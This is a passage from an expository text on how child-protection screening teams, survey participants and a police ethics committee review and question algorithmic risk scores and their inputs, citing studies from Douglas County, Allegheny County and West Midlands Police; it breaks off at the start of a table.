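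Panels decided most quickly when the family had no record and the allegation clearly fell short of abuse or neglect. Most reports were less clear. Callers often left out important facts, a divorcing parent might not be a reliable witness, and a long family record could make it hard to pick out the events that mattered.

### How teams responded to the score

When the score matched the decision a team had just made, someone said so and the team moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with the team's decision.

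Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. A member of one team called 12 "a very neutral number for me." Another team could not decide about a complicated report, and seeing its score of 8 did not help. At the time, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years, so the 8 should have been fairly reassuring. The screen displayed these percentages beside the score, but the teams discussed only the score.

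Teams paid the most attention to scores that contradicted their own judgment, but they usually tried to explain the score away rather than reconsider the decision. Sometimes they argued that the tool relied too much on the past. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents' substance use were old and the agency had already investigated them. In another case, where a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother, a worker guessed that the score would have been 1 without the family's record, since the injury was not among the tool's inputs.

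Others thought the tool gave too much weight to a single risk factor, especially alcohol. One report alleged that the parents drank heavily but also noted that they had been sober for two weeks, which staff thought the tool would miss.

Staff also pointed to context the tool lacked. In one case, they thought the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was now staying with a different parent and a new step-parent. They justified four other decisions to close a report by noting that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

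Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether reports with higher scores were more likely to be investigated. They found no association (p = 0.72), but the margin of error is wide. If one report scored 10 points higher than another, its odds of being investigated could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the other's. The test also cannot show whether the score influenced the team or the team merely agreed with it. A team that ignored the score might still investigate high-scoring families more often, because it reads much of the history the score is based on.

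The transcripts give better evidence of the score's influence because they capture the discussion before and after the team opened it. A high score changed the outcome for only two reports. In the first, a team had decided to close an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16. One member returned to the child's cuts, which could have come from scratching, and argued that nobody had ruled out abuse. In the second, a team had closed an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had another open report. After seeing a score of 20, a member said somebody needed to talk to the family. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a single investigation.

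Both changes led to more intervention. This fits the results of the county's full trial, in which teams with the tool were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, according to Eiermann and colleagues.

### Wrong guesses about the inputs

Staff sometimes made a game of guessing the score before they opened it, and their guesses revealed what they thought went into it. They correctly expected a long child protection history to produce a high score, but they also expected one when a parent had a criminal record, which the model did not use. One worker reasoned that a score was probably low because the family's past included only a drink-driving charge. The team that discussed the newly sober parents attributed the high score to the alcohol allegation, but the model did not use the report that contained it.

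All staff had attended a three-hour training session, where they were told that the score was based on past child welfare and benefits records and not on the new report. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the tool used. A 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes interviews in which screeners there also did not know the tool's inputs or weights. Some had rerun the tool with slightly different data to try to work them out.

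Such mistakes can distort a decision in the opposite direction from double counting. In the earlier example, a family's history put a child's odds of entering care at 4:9, or 31 percent. Suppose the father also has a conviction that doubles the odds. The model's inputs don't include it, so the team should raise the odds to 8:9, or 47 percent. A team that thinks the score already covers criminal records will leave the risk at 31 percent. A short list of inputs beside the score would help prevent this.

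### Sound judgement or rationalization

These teams were arguably doing their job. They had been trained not to let the score dictate a decision, and the model did not account for the new report, so they had to weigh it themselves. The new step-parent is close to a "broken-leg" case, because the fact matters and may well not have been reflected in the score.

But the teams applied their criticisms selectively. If a score of 19 is unreliable because the model ignores the new report, so is a score of 2, yet nobody objected to a low score when the team wanted to close the case. They also blamed scores on inputs that the model did not have. They seem to have been defending decisions they had already made.

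Both readings are probably right about some cases, and the high threshold that Grove and Meehl proposed for overrides helps to show which reading fits which case. The argument about the step-parent would meet that threshold if someone checked that the model's inputs did not include this fact. The alcohol argument fails because the allegation could not have raised the score. The argument that a family's problems were in the past is weaker than it sounds, since the model could count recent referrals separately and its score may already have reflected some of the difference between old and recent problems.

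The transcripts don't record what later happened to the children whose reports were closed despite a high score, so researchers can't use them to tell whether the teams were right. Haim and Vaithianathan found that, in the large western county they studied, the score predicted removal within two years and the teams' decisions did not. This is limited evidence against the teams, because investigations themselves affect removals and the teams' task is to apply a legal test rather than to forecast a removal.

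### What a panel costs

At 12.15 minutes each, five reports take about an hour, so a panel of five spends about one person-hour per report. The teams that Haim and Vaithianathan studied had up to four members and discussed up to four reports in an hour, so a team of four discussing four reports also spent about one person-hour on each.

A panel of five uses about 1,000 person-hours for every 1,000 reports. One worker following the same steps at the same pace would need about 200 hours. The agency could spend the 800 hours saved, which is 20 weeks of work for one full-time employee, on visits to families. A single worker might go faster because there would be no discussion, or slower because nobody would share the reading.

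These figures don't include the work hotline staff do to take the call and write it up before the team meets. In Allegheny County, where screeners work individually, a call takes 25 to 35 minutes, including gathering the information and writing the report.

The time panels take also affects which families get one. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, about a quarter of hotline calls never reach a team. If a team runs out of time on a busy day, the supervisor who leads it decides the remaining reports alone.

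By comparison, adding a score takes the team little time and may save some. The Allegheny review cites an estimate from Colorado that the screening tool cut the time to process each report by about 5 percent. If that applied to the Douglas County meetings, it would save about 36 seconds per report, or three person-minutes for a team of five.

### Whether the order matters

The Douglas County transcripts are hard to reconcile with the larger Colorado trial, in which children came to less harm when teams had the score. The Allegheny review identifies the county in that trial as Larimer. One obvious difference is that teams in the larger trial heard the score before they deliberated, whereas Douglas County teams had already formed a view when they saw it, and mostly defended that view. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score changes which children a team compares a child with, and an early score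 could do this more easily.

However, the two counties also differed in their staff, their families and the period studied. Eiermann and colleagues had conversations from the tool's early days but no hospital records, while Grimon and Mills had hospital records and written notes but no recordings. The teams that Grimon and Mills studied did not investigate high-scoring children more often either, so recordings of their meetings might also have shown people rarely changing their minds. The score may also have helped some children in Douglas County in ways that the transcripts could not capture. To isolate the effect of the order, one county would have to assign it at random and follow the children afterwards.

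A score shown late may still sway decisions. Screeners in Allegheny County also see the score only after reviewing the facts, but their decisions moved towards it.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County uses a screener and a supervisor instead of a panel. The screener takes the call, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate, and the supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, both have had access to a model's score from 1 to 20. In the early years, a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal triggered a "mandatory" flag, which meant the county would investigate unless a supervisor approved closing the report.

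A software fault then created an accidental experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. Screeners saw the resulting scores without knowing about the fault, but they could still look up the correct records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the model should have produced.

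Screeners often compensated for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent of underestimated cases for investigation, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

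Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. The county investigated 66 percent of all cases that displayed the mandatory flag, and still investigated 57 percent of those where the flag was wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found the same imbalance after accounting for the details of each report. An underestimated score raised the chance of an investigation by about 12 percentage points relative to a correct score, while an overestimated one lowered it by only about 4. They suggest that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about making a needless visit. It may also be easier to notice a history that the score has missed than to notice that nothing in the record supports a high score.

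This does not prove that screeners spotted the errors. The correct score summarizes the same records they were reading, so their decisions would tend to match it even if they ignored the number on the screen. The researchers also recalculated the correct scores later, when some records had changed. For example, an investigation might have identified a different adult as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered much less than the fault itself.

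The episode shows that reviewers with access to the underlying facts can limit the damage from a bad score, even when they do not know it is bad. They did not need long experience to do so. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 screeners who joined before the tool was introduced with 16 who joined afterwards, and found no evidence that either group was better at making up for the errors. The newer screeners followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for them and 0.8 for their senior colleagues.

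But correcting individual decisions did not repair the model. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found the fault if the screen had displayed the inputs. They also see a danger in displaying them, because screeners might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the original records. To catch this kind of error, a panel would need to compare the inputs with those records.

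### How often supervisors overrode the flag

The flag allowed plenty of disagreement even though it was called mandatory, but estimates of how much vary. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives one estimate.

| Source | Period | Flagged cases closed without an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | August 2016 to December 2017 | 34% |
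| Cheng and Chouldechova | December 2016 to July 2018 | 37% |
| Cheng and colleagues | August 2016 to May 2018 | 21% |

The Allegheny review puts the figure at about a quarter. The figures probably vary partly because the researchers counted different things. Cheng and Chouldechova counted reports, while Cheng and colleagues counted children, so a report naming four children counts four times in the second study's figure. If supervisors are less willing to close reports that name several children, the rate per child will be lower than the rate per report.

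Even at the lowest figure, supervisors were not routinely approving whatever the tool recommended. The flag still had an effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county investigated 58 percent of cases at this level of risk before the tool and 71 percent afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent. Supervisors had to take an extra step to refuse a recommendation, which may explain why the score had more influence here than in Douglas County. The two counties also differ in whether an individual or a team reviews the case, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the flag from that of the panel.

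A high override rate does not by itself show good judgement, because a supervisor who closed a third of flagged reports at random would have the same rate as one who closed a third by picking out the families that did not need a visit.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Cheng and colleagues compared what staff did with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool's score alone. They assumed that the county would then have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else.

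| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The tool alone, simulated | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

When staff used the tool, the racial gap in investigation rates was less than half the gap under a simulated policy of following the tool alone. Most of the difference came from staff investigating fewer Black children, since their rate for white children was only about 2 percentage points higher. Out of every 100 Black children, staff did not investigate about 22 who would have been investigated under the simulated policy, but they added about 13 others.

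Using 15 as the cut-off exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the tool's gap there is its second widest for any cut-off from 10 to 20. But staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off in that range. In interviews and observations with 13 workers and supervisors, Cheng and colleagues found that staff weighed everything they knew about a family and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

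A smaller racial gap in investigation rates is not always fairer. If a larger share of reported Black children are in danger, perhaps because their families are poorer, equal investigation rates would leave some of them unprotected. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than the workers did. They argue that the workers had different goals, such as dealing with an immediate threat to a child's safety.

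In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to see whether the tool changed what staff did. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The gap fell by 3.3 points after the launch. When they compared similar cases among the highest-scoring reports, the gap started at 9.2 points and fell by 6.

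They credit much of this to the flag. Screeners had been investigating high-scoring Black children more often than white children with similar scores, and the flag pushed them towards investigating both. Mistakes also became rarer. One measure is the share of reports that the county closed only for a child to enter foster care within six months. It fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black children.

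These results call for some caution because they come from comparing periods before and after the launch, and the overall gap in investigations widened again in later years, although the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. The gap in removals also fell, by 1.7 points, but the estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Two of the three researchers built the tool. The Allegheny review, which relied on an earlier draft, reported that the gap among the highest-risk reports had fallen by 83 percent, but the figure in the published paper is 65 percent.

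In the first study, staff discretion narrowed the gap that the tool alone would have produced, while in the second, a limit on discretion narrowed the gap among the highest-risk families. Both findings can be true because the first study compares staff with a hypothetical agency that follows every score, and the second compares them with their own past decisions. An agency that wanted both benefits might let reviewers depart freely from most scores but require a second person's approval to depart from the highest ones.

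Researchers also disagree about how much of the remaining gap has to do with race itself. Cheng and Chouldechova found that in 2019, after the repair, reports about Black children were 5.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children with the same score. After they adjusted for the month, the supervisor and details such as the type of allegation and the number and ages of the children, the difference shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared children who seemed equally likely to need foster care if left at home, and estimated that a gap of roughly 6 to 7 points remained after the launch.

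The disagreement is partly about whether the details of an allegation are a neutral explanation. If a teacher is quicker to report a Black family for neglect, or describes the same messy kitchen in harsher terms, then an analysis that adjusts for the allegation misses some of the bias the child still experiences. A screening team has the same difficulty, since it reads the teacher's words and has only a few minutes to decide how far to trust them.

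## Surveys and workshops on which inputs a model should use

Model reviewers can change the formula behind a score, starting with its inputs, while a screening team has to use the formula as it is. Researchers have studied how people choose inputs mostly through surveys and small workshops, where the answers didn't affect anyone's freedom or family.

### Why people call an input unfair

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS in autumn 2017. The survey covered ten subjects from the tool's long questionnaire. For each subject, respondents read a sample question and rated how fair it was to use such information when deciding on bail.

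About a third of the respondents were online workers, nearly all of whom accepted the current charge (95 percent) and the defendant's own criminal record (94 percent). But more than half called five of the ten inputs unfair: education and behaviour at school (71 percent), social life (70 percent), the criminal records of family and friends (67 percent), neighbourhood safety (64 percent) and attitudes to crime (51 percent). The other respondents, whom a survey firm had recruited to resemble the US population, ranked the inputs similarly but disagreed more among themselves.

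The ten inputs did not include race or sex, so a panel that checked only for those would have missed everything these respondents objected to.

The researchers proposed that people judge an input by eight properties. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate every input on each property. The table shows how the odds of calling an input fair changed with each extra point on a property.

| Property | Example from the questionnaire | Change in odds per point |
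|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the decision | School grades, which may seem irrelevant | × 2.47 |
| Causes the outcome | The current charge | × 1.29 |
| Possible to assess reliably | Whether a hungry person has a right to steal | × 1.27 |
| Under the person's control | A parent's arrest, which is not | × 1.18 |
| Private | Drug use as a juvenile | × 0.95 |
| Creates a vicious cycle | Friends' arrests | × 0.84 |
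| Worsens outcomes for a protected group | Crime in the neighbourhood | × 0.95 (not significant) |
| Results from belonging to a protected group | Friends' arrests | × 1.03 (not significant) |

Relevance mattered most by far. Someone with a 50 percent chance of calling an input fair would have a 71 percent chance if they rated it one point more relevant. But people who dislike an input may call it irrelevant for that reason, which could explain part of the link. The two properties related to discrimination had no clear effect, but the survey left out the most obviously sensitive inputs, so people may still care about discrimination.

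A single formula using the eight ratings correctly predicted 88 percent of the online workers' verdicts, compared with 57 percent for always guessing "fair". Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people weigh the properties similarly but disagree about which inputs have them, especially when the properties involve cause and effect. Two panel members who argue over neighbourhood safety may really disagree about whether living in an unsafe area makes someone more likely to break bail. Data could help settle that, so a panel needs evidence about each input as well as its name.

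### Who answers the question

A second survey, of 329 people, included age, gender and race among its eight inputs. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) found that left-leaning respondents generally thought it less fair to use an algorithm for bail decisions, whatever its inputs. People across the political spectrum still ranked the inputs in a similar order. Personal experience closely related to bail decisions also affected people's answers. The survey asked, for example, whether they had attended a bail hearing or served on a jury.

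How an agency frames the task can affect whether panels agree. A left-leaning panel and a right-leaning panel may well choose the same inputs if asked to name the three worst, but they may produce quite different models if asked to vote each input in or out.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 American graduates which facts a tool for predicting reoffending should use. Of the graduates, 91.5 percent supported using criminal history, 35.5 percent age, 17.5 percent sex and 6 percent race.

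In their main experiment, the researchers showed participants pairs of real Maryland defendants with similar criminal records, one rated high risk by a model and the other low risk. Some participants also saw each defendant's race, sex or age. Participants called the different ratings fair 54 to 58 percent of the time, and seeing this extra information made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that comparisons between defendants should take account of age and sex but ignore race. Because participants' fairness judgments did not differ significantly, that conclusion has to rest on other grounds, such as their written comments and, for age, US law. In 41 of the 66 comments that mentioned age, participants used it to defend the different ratings, often arguing that a younger person was less mature. In 11 of the 13 that mentioned race, they called the difference unfair and gave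 race no weight.

Most research of this kind covers a few places and subjects. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies, including 23 from the United States and 11 on criminal justice. Albach and Wright provide some evidence that the answers carry over to child protection. They asked about six kinds of decision, including that one, and found that people mostly judged inputs consistently across them.

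### What discussion adds

In *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019) asked 90 online workers to judge 11 possible inputs to a model of reoffending. Thirty people worked alone. Another 30 worked in groups of three with a randomly chosen leader, who decided when to move on, and the last 30 in groups of three without a leader. A chatbot took them through the same steps for each input:

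1. It showed a graph of how the chance of reoffending varied with the input.
2. Each person voted privately to include or exclude the input.
3. Group members discussed their reasons, while people working alone typed theirs.
4. If a group's first vote was not unanimous, its members voted again in private.

Two of the inputs, height and dominant hand, were fakes, and their invented graphs showed tall and left-handed defendants reoffending more. Most participants rejected both, so they were not accepting every input that seemed to predict well. But some deferred to the graphs. One participant wrote about race, "I really hate to include this one, but the chart doesn't lie."

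Groups disagreed on the first vote 74 times. In the second votes, members changed 48 of their 222 answers, and the majority view changed in 14 of the 74 cases. People changed 30 percent of their votes in groups with a leader and 15 percent in groups without one. In the groups with a leader, women changed 40 percent of their votes and men 19 percent, a gap that did not appear in the other groups. Some of the extra changes may therefore reflect deference rather than persuasion, although the leader's only power was to move the group along.

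One discussion shows both the value and the risk of outside knowledge. A participant pointed out that drink-driving is a felony in some states and a misdemeanour in others, so the seriousness of a charge might not mean the same thing everywhere. This persuaded the other two members to change their votes. But someone who knew the data could have told them that the objection had little force for this model, because all the defendants came from one Florida county, under one state's law.

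Van Berkel and colleagues compared the three set-ups by how often people agreed with the overall majority. People working alone agreed with it 73 percent of the time, groups without a leader 81 percent and groups with a leader 86 percent. Only the difference between people working alone and groups with a leader was statistically significant. Groups whose members differed more in age, gender, race and income also agreed more with the majority, especially after discussion.

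The scores measure agreement with the majority, so they don't show that diverse groups choose better inputs. The researchers claim only that a verdict matching the majority's may be more widely acceptable. Group members also cast most of the votes that determined the majority. Both kinds of group voted to exclude race and people working alone did not, so those working alone scored lower partly because the groups outvoted them. The diversity result comes from only 20 groups.

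### How the display changes the verdict

People can find the same input more or less acceptable depending on how it is presented. Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, showed some participants a written summary of the data and others a scatterplot with one dot per person. The 75 people in the analysis judged inputs for two models, one predicting reoffending and the other loan repayment.

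Overall, people were more willing to include an input when they read a written summary than when they saw scatterplots, but the opposite was true for demographic inputs. In the loan task, a participant with a 50 percent chance of accepting an input after seeing the scatterplots would have had about a 68 percent chance with the written summary if the input was the size of the loan, and about a 31 percent chance if it was the borrower's age. People were less willing to include inputs in the reoffending model when they were shown which defendants had reoffended, but showing who had repaid made no such difference in the loan model.

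Since neither format is neutral, an agency could show a panel both and treat any input on which the panel changes its verdict as unsettled. It should also check that members can read the charts, because several people who saw scatterplots split by outcome said they struggled to read them.

The display may also help explain why the earlier studies differed so much on age. In the 2019 experiment, 87 percent of people would include age, compared with 35.5 percent in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, although support for using criminal history was nearly the same. The 2019 participants had seen a graph of how reoffending varied with age. But the questions were also worded differently, and everyone in the later survey had a degree. In the 2021 experiment, people with more education rated inputs as less fair, as did women.

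### Building a model from past decisions

In *Deliberating with AI*, Zhang, Walker and colleagues (2023) had nine students and seven faculty members at an American public university build their own models to see how including an input would change a model, which a graph of that input does not show. The aim was to help people examine past admissions decisions and improve future ones, not to automate those decisions. Participants used records of 2,207 applications to a master's programme from 2013 to 2019, with 18 inputs. The records excluded essays and letters of recommendation for privacy reasons. Students and faculty met in separate online sessions of up to two and a half hours.

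Participants looked at the spread of each input and at a model trained on all 18, which matched roughly three quarters or more of past decisions. The model's weights gave them an idea of what earlier committees had rewarded. Some students were surprised that the GRE, a standard admissions test, had counted so much and that research awards had a small negative weight. Faculty members were less surprised because most had served on an admissions committee.

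Each person chose inputs alone and wrote down reasons. The group then compared choices on a shared screen and agreed on a common list. They usually decided by majority, and the facilitator broke ties. The private choices differed most on formal qualifications and gender.

| Input | Students who included it (of 9) | Faculty who included it (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 9 | 7 |
| First in the family to earn a degree | 8 | 7 |
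| Standing of undergraduate institution | 4 | 6 |
| Already holds a master's degree | 1 | 6 |
| Ethnicity | 4 | 5 |
| Gender | 1 | 4 |

The university is not allowed to use gender or ethnicity in admissions decisions, and the researchers included them only for discussion. Faculty members were more likely than students to select both, but they tended to avoid talking about them in the group. Without the private selections, their silence could have been mistaken for opposition. One student left out gender because the records allowed only "male" and "female", and she did not know how a model would treat anyone else.

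The software trained one model on each person's list and another on the group's list, while participants watched a short video about the process.

**Evaluating.** Participants compared the weights in the two models, looked at error rates and browsed anonymous profiles of past applicants, including some on whom a model and the committee had disagreed. An "error" meant only that a model disagreed with a past committee, which may itself have been wrong. Participants also saw two mathematical definitions of fairness, which they found hard to follow. Nearly all the students preferred a model that would admit some people past committees had rejected. Faculty members worried more about admitting someone who would then fail.

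Some participants changed their minds after seeing the results. One student had valued awards in principle but decided they were irrelevant after reading the profiles. Another had left out whether applicants were the first in their family to earn a degree, but said she would now include it because the group's model had not penalised those applicants. A faculty member said the discussions had shifted her attention from how to assess applicants to how to widen their opportunities.

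Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether any of this led to better admissions decisions. They considered using graduates' jobs or grades, but the university did not collect complete job data and had no later information about applicants it had rejected. No rejected applicants took part, though they might have had the most to say about the inputs.

Separating students from faculty did not remove every difference in power either. One faculty member thought test scores disadvantaged Indigenous applicants, and a colleague's argument for them hurt her so much that she had to look away from the screen. She told the researchers only afterwards, and also mentioned differences in seniority within the group.

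### Public votes on a model's design

In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) surveyed many more people, 517 in all, but did not have them discuss their answers. Most participants came from a music website. The survey was about a model that would predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance.

Participants made four choices about the model's design. They could train it on records from any combination of nine racial and ethnic groups, which gives 511 options. They also had four options for using race and sex as inputs, four for handling income, and two for the type of model, simple or complex. Together these allow 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 models. The researchers trained all of them to see how the public's favourites compared.

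The most popular design kept every group's records, included both race and sex, left income unchanged and used the complex model. It came close to the best available trade-off between accuracy and the gap between racial groups, so neither could be improved much without worsening the other. Developers could use such votes to rule out unpopular designs before paying to train them.

But developers would have to choose the cut-off carefully. About half the participants agreed on which groups' records to use, and the second most popular answer was to use only white people's records. A developer who kept the top two answers would have included that one. In a discussion, someone could at least have asked how such a model would work for everyone else.

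### What removing an input can do

The surveys asked about inputs one at a time, so people did not have to consider whether one input could act as a proxy for another. Van Berkel and colleagues warn that proxies for race can remain after a model drops race itself.

In an invented example, two groups, X and Y, are the same size. According to police records, 30 percent of people in X and 10 percent in Y are arrested again. In X, 80 percent of people live in district A, compared with 20 percent in Y, and everyone else lives in district B. Within each group, the rearrest rate is the same in both districts.

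| Person | Score with group as an input | Score with district only |
|---|---|---|
| X, district A | 30% | 26% |
| X, district B | 30% | 14% |
| Y, district A | 10% | 26% |
| Y, district B | 10% | 14% |

Removing group membership from the inputs cuts the average gap between X and Y from 20 points to about 7. The remaining gap comes through district, and members of Y who live in district A now score more than twice their recorded rate. If the panel also removes district, everyone scores 20 percent, which closes the gap but means the score no longer distinguishes between people.

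Whether the original scores were better depends on why the rates differ, since police may simply watch X more closely.

Removing an input can also hurt the people it seems to protect. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have identical criminal records, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women will reoffend. A court detains anyone whose risk is above 25 percent. If the model includes sex as an input, the men score 40 percent and the women 20 percent, so the court releases the women. If the model leaves it out, everyone scores 30 percent and the court detains the women too. Detaining the women prevents 20 of them from reoffending but also locks up 80 who would not have.

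A man with the same record could still object that under the first model he is jailed for being a man. His complaint does not depend on the model being inaccurate, so better data cannot answer it. Many respondents in the 2017 survey shared the intuition behind it, since they were less likely to accept inputs outside a person's control. A panel may reasonably exclude such an input on principle even if the model becomes less accurate, but it should know how much accuracy would be lost. The developers can retrain the model without the disputed input and show the panel how many mistakes each version makes for each group.

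Developers can also remove an input from the formula but keep it in the records. One faculty member in the admissions workshop wanted to know applicants' gender and ethnicity to monitor diversity, but did not otherwise use them in decisions. Van Berkel and colleagues suggest using a panel's objections to choose which traits a fairness-correcting algorithm should protect. Developers need data on a trait to test whether the correction has worked.

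### When people accept a sensitive input

People may become more willing to accept a sensitive input if they learn that it helps a disadvantaged group, but the evidence is indirect. Summarising earlier surveys, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that people see an input as fairer when it makes predictions more accurate and less fair when it widens gaps between demographic groups. This suggests that people would see race or sex as a fairer input if they were shown that using it narrows a gap.

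The student who changed her mind about first-generation applicants fits this pattern, but she is one person, and she learned only that the input did no harm. In a loan experiment by Saxena and colleagues, telling people the applicants' race changed their views on how to divide the money fairly. The researchers attributed this to support for affirmative action.

The results on race differed between the two 2025 studies, perhaps because the models had different uses. Only 6 percent of people wanted race in a tool that could keep someone in jail, while the most popular design for the health insurance model included it. An agency might use the insurance model to decide where to send information about coverage, so a more accurate prediction could help someone. But the studies also recruited different people and asked different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

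None of these experiments tested the idea directly. Researchers could do so by telling a random half of participants that a model wrongly detains fewer Black defendants when race is an input, then comparing how many people in each half would keep that input.

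## Standing committees that question a model's inputs

Standing committees, unlike survey and workshop participants, examine models that an agency plans to use, and the agency's staff have to answer their questions. The committees at French universities set a model's weights themselves, while those in an English police force and the city of Amsterdam could only advise.

### Who advises West Midlands Police

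West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, set up a Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build models from police records. In 2019 the region's police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, created a committee to advise on the Lab's projects.

Under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee's members typically include two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant and four local residents. A human rights group, a crime prevention organisation, the force and the commissioner's office each supply a representative. Members are unpaid and usually serve for three years. The commissioner appoints the chair, who cannot represent the force or the commissioner's office.

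A proposal normally moves through these steps:

1. The Lab takes it to the force's senior managers.
2. If they approve, the committee receives the papers, usually a week before it meets.
3. Lab staff present the project, answer questions and leave the room.
4. Members agree on their advice by consensus, and anyone who disagrees can have the minutes record it.
5. The chief constable, who runs the force, decides whether to go ahead. The commissioner must also consent if the project is not purely operational.
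6. The committee later gets a chance to review how the force plans to act on the results and whether this worked.

The committee can advise the force to approve a project, approve it with minor or major amendments, or reject it. It can also ask for more information or, once a project is in use, recommend a change of course. The chief constable and commissioner must consider the advice but need not follow it, though they ordinarily give reasons when they don't. In very exceptional cases, such as matters of national security, the chief constable can keep a project from the committee but must tell the commissioner why.

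### The offender model's fifty inputs

At its first formal meeting, in April 2019, the committee considered a tool for offender managers, the police staff who supervise repeat offenders and try to keep them from reoffending. One part of the tool gave each person a harm score based on the crimes they had been charged with. The other part predicted who would move from a low or medium harm score to a high one. Offender managers would look at each person the model picked out and decide whether to offer help, such as job training or drug treatment.

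The minutes, published as the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2019), record objections to several inputs. Members thought stop-and-search records could carry police bias into the model, particularly records of searches that found nothing. They worried that intelligence reports might implicate people simply for knowing an offender. They also questioned the use of old records and of data about young people. The Lab had already removed ethnicity, but members asked which other inputs might act as proxies for it. They told the Lab to justify each input and voted unanimously to ask for more information.

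West Midlands Police (2019) replied in writing that July with a list of 50 inputs. Most described a person's criminal history, such as the number of crimes in the past two years. Others covered age, positive drug tests, the number of times officers had searched the person, and how central the person was in a network of offenders. The Lab said it used intelligence only from reliable sources, and only if the source knew the information directly or someone had corroborated it.

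Thirteen of the inputs came from software that sorted intelligence reports into topics. The list used names such as "topic5_max_value" for them but included no description of topic 5, so a member could not have judged whether that input was fair to use.

The reply also set out how the harm score measured the seriousness of a crime. The Lab took the base-10 logarithm of the number of days in the guideline sentence for a first offence, then reduced the result for older crimes. Before that reduction, a crime with a 10-day guideline counted as 1 and one with a 1,000-day guideline counted as 3. When members objected that guidelines differ from the sentences courts actually impose, the Lab answered that its measure correlated closely, at about 0.8, with a national one based on actual sentences.

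To look for proxies, the Lab tried to predict ethnicity from the inputs. It found that each input had almost no effect on the odds and concluded that none of them identified ethnicity. The test did not prove this, although a data scientist or officer later told researchers that it had "provably" settled the question. In the Lab's own example, age at first recorded crime multiplied the odds of being southern rather than northern European by 0.95. If that is the effect of one year, a ten-year difference would multiply the odds by 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Small effects from several inputs can also add up. The Lab could have reported how often it predicted ethnicity correctly from all 50 inputs together, or how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group.

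When the committee met again that month, members also asked what the force would do with the results. A chief inspector told them the force was managing about 6,000 offenders, but the model's data produced roughly 48,000. If the force managed everyone, the average caseload for its 314 offender managers would rise from about 19 people to about 153. She believed many of those people would not need managing. According to the July minutes from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, members wanted evidence that offender managers were missing high-risk people. They again voted unanimously to ask for more information.

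The Lab had promised to examine the effect of leaving out fruitless searches when it rebuilt the model, and it did remove them. This is the clearest case of an input changing after the committee objected. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of the committee, quotes or paraphrases a police or Lab interviewee as saying that removing disputed data had not made the model less accurate. The Lab also appears to have dropped the unexplained topics, but the evaluation does not link that to the committee's questions.

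### A model that was 92 percent accurate

Offender managers tested the rebuilt model, and the Lab measured its performance between September 2021 and April 2022. The model classified 92 percent of people correctly. It flagged 75 percent of those who moved into the high-harm group and correctly cleared 93 percent of those who did not. Only 38 percent of the people it flagged moved into that group. These percentages imply roughly the following numbers for every 1,000 offenders.

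| | Moved to high harm | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
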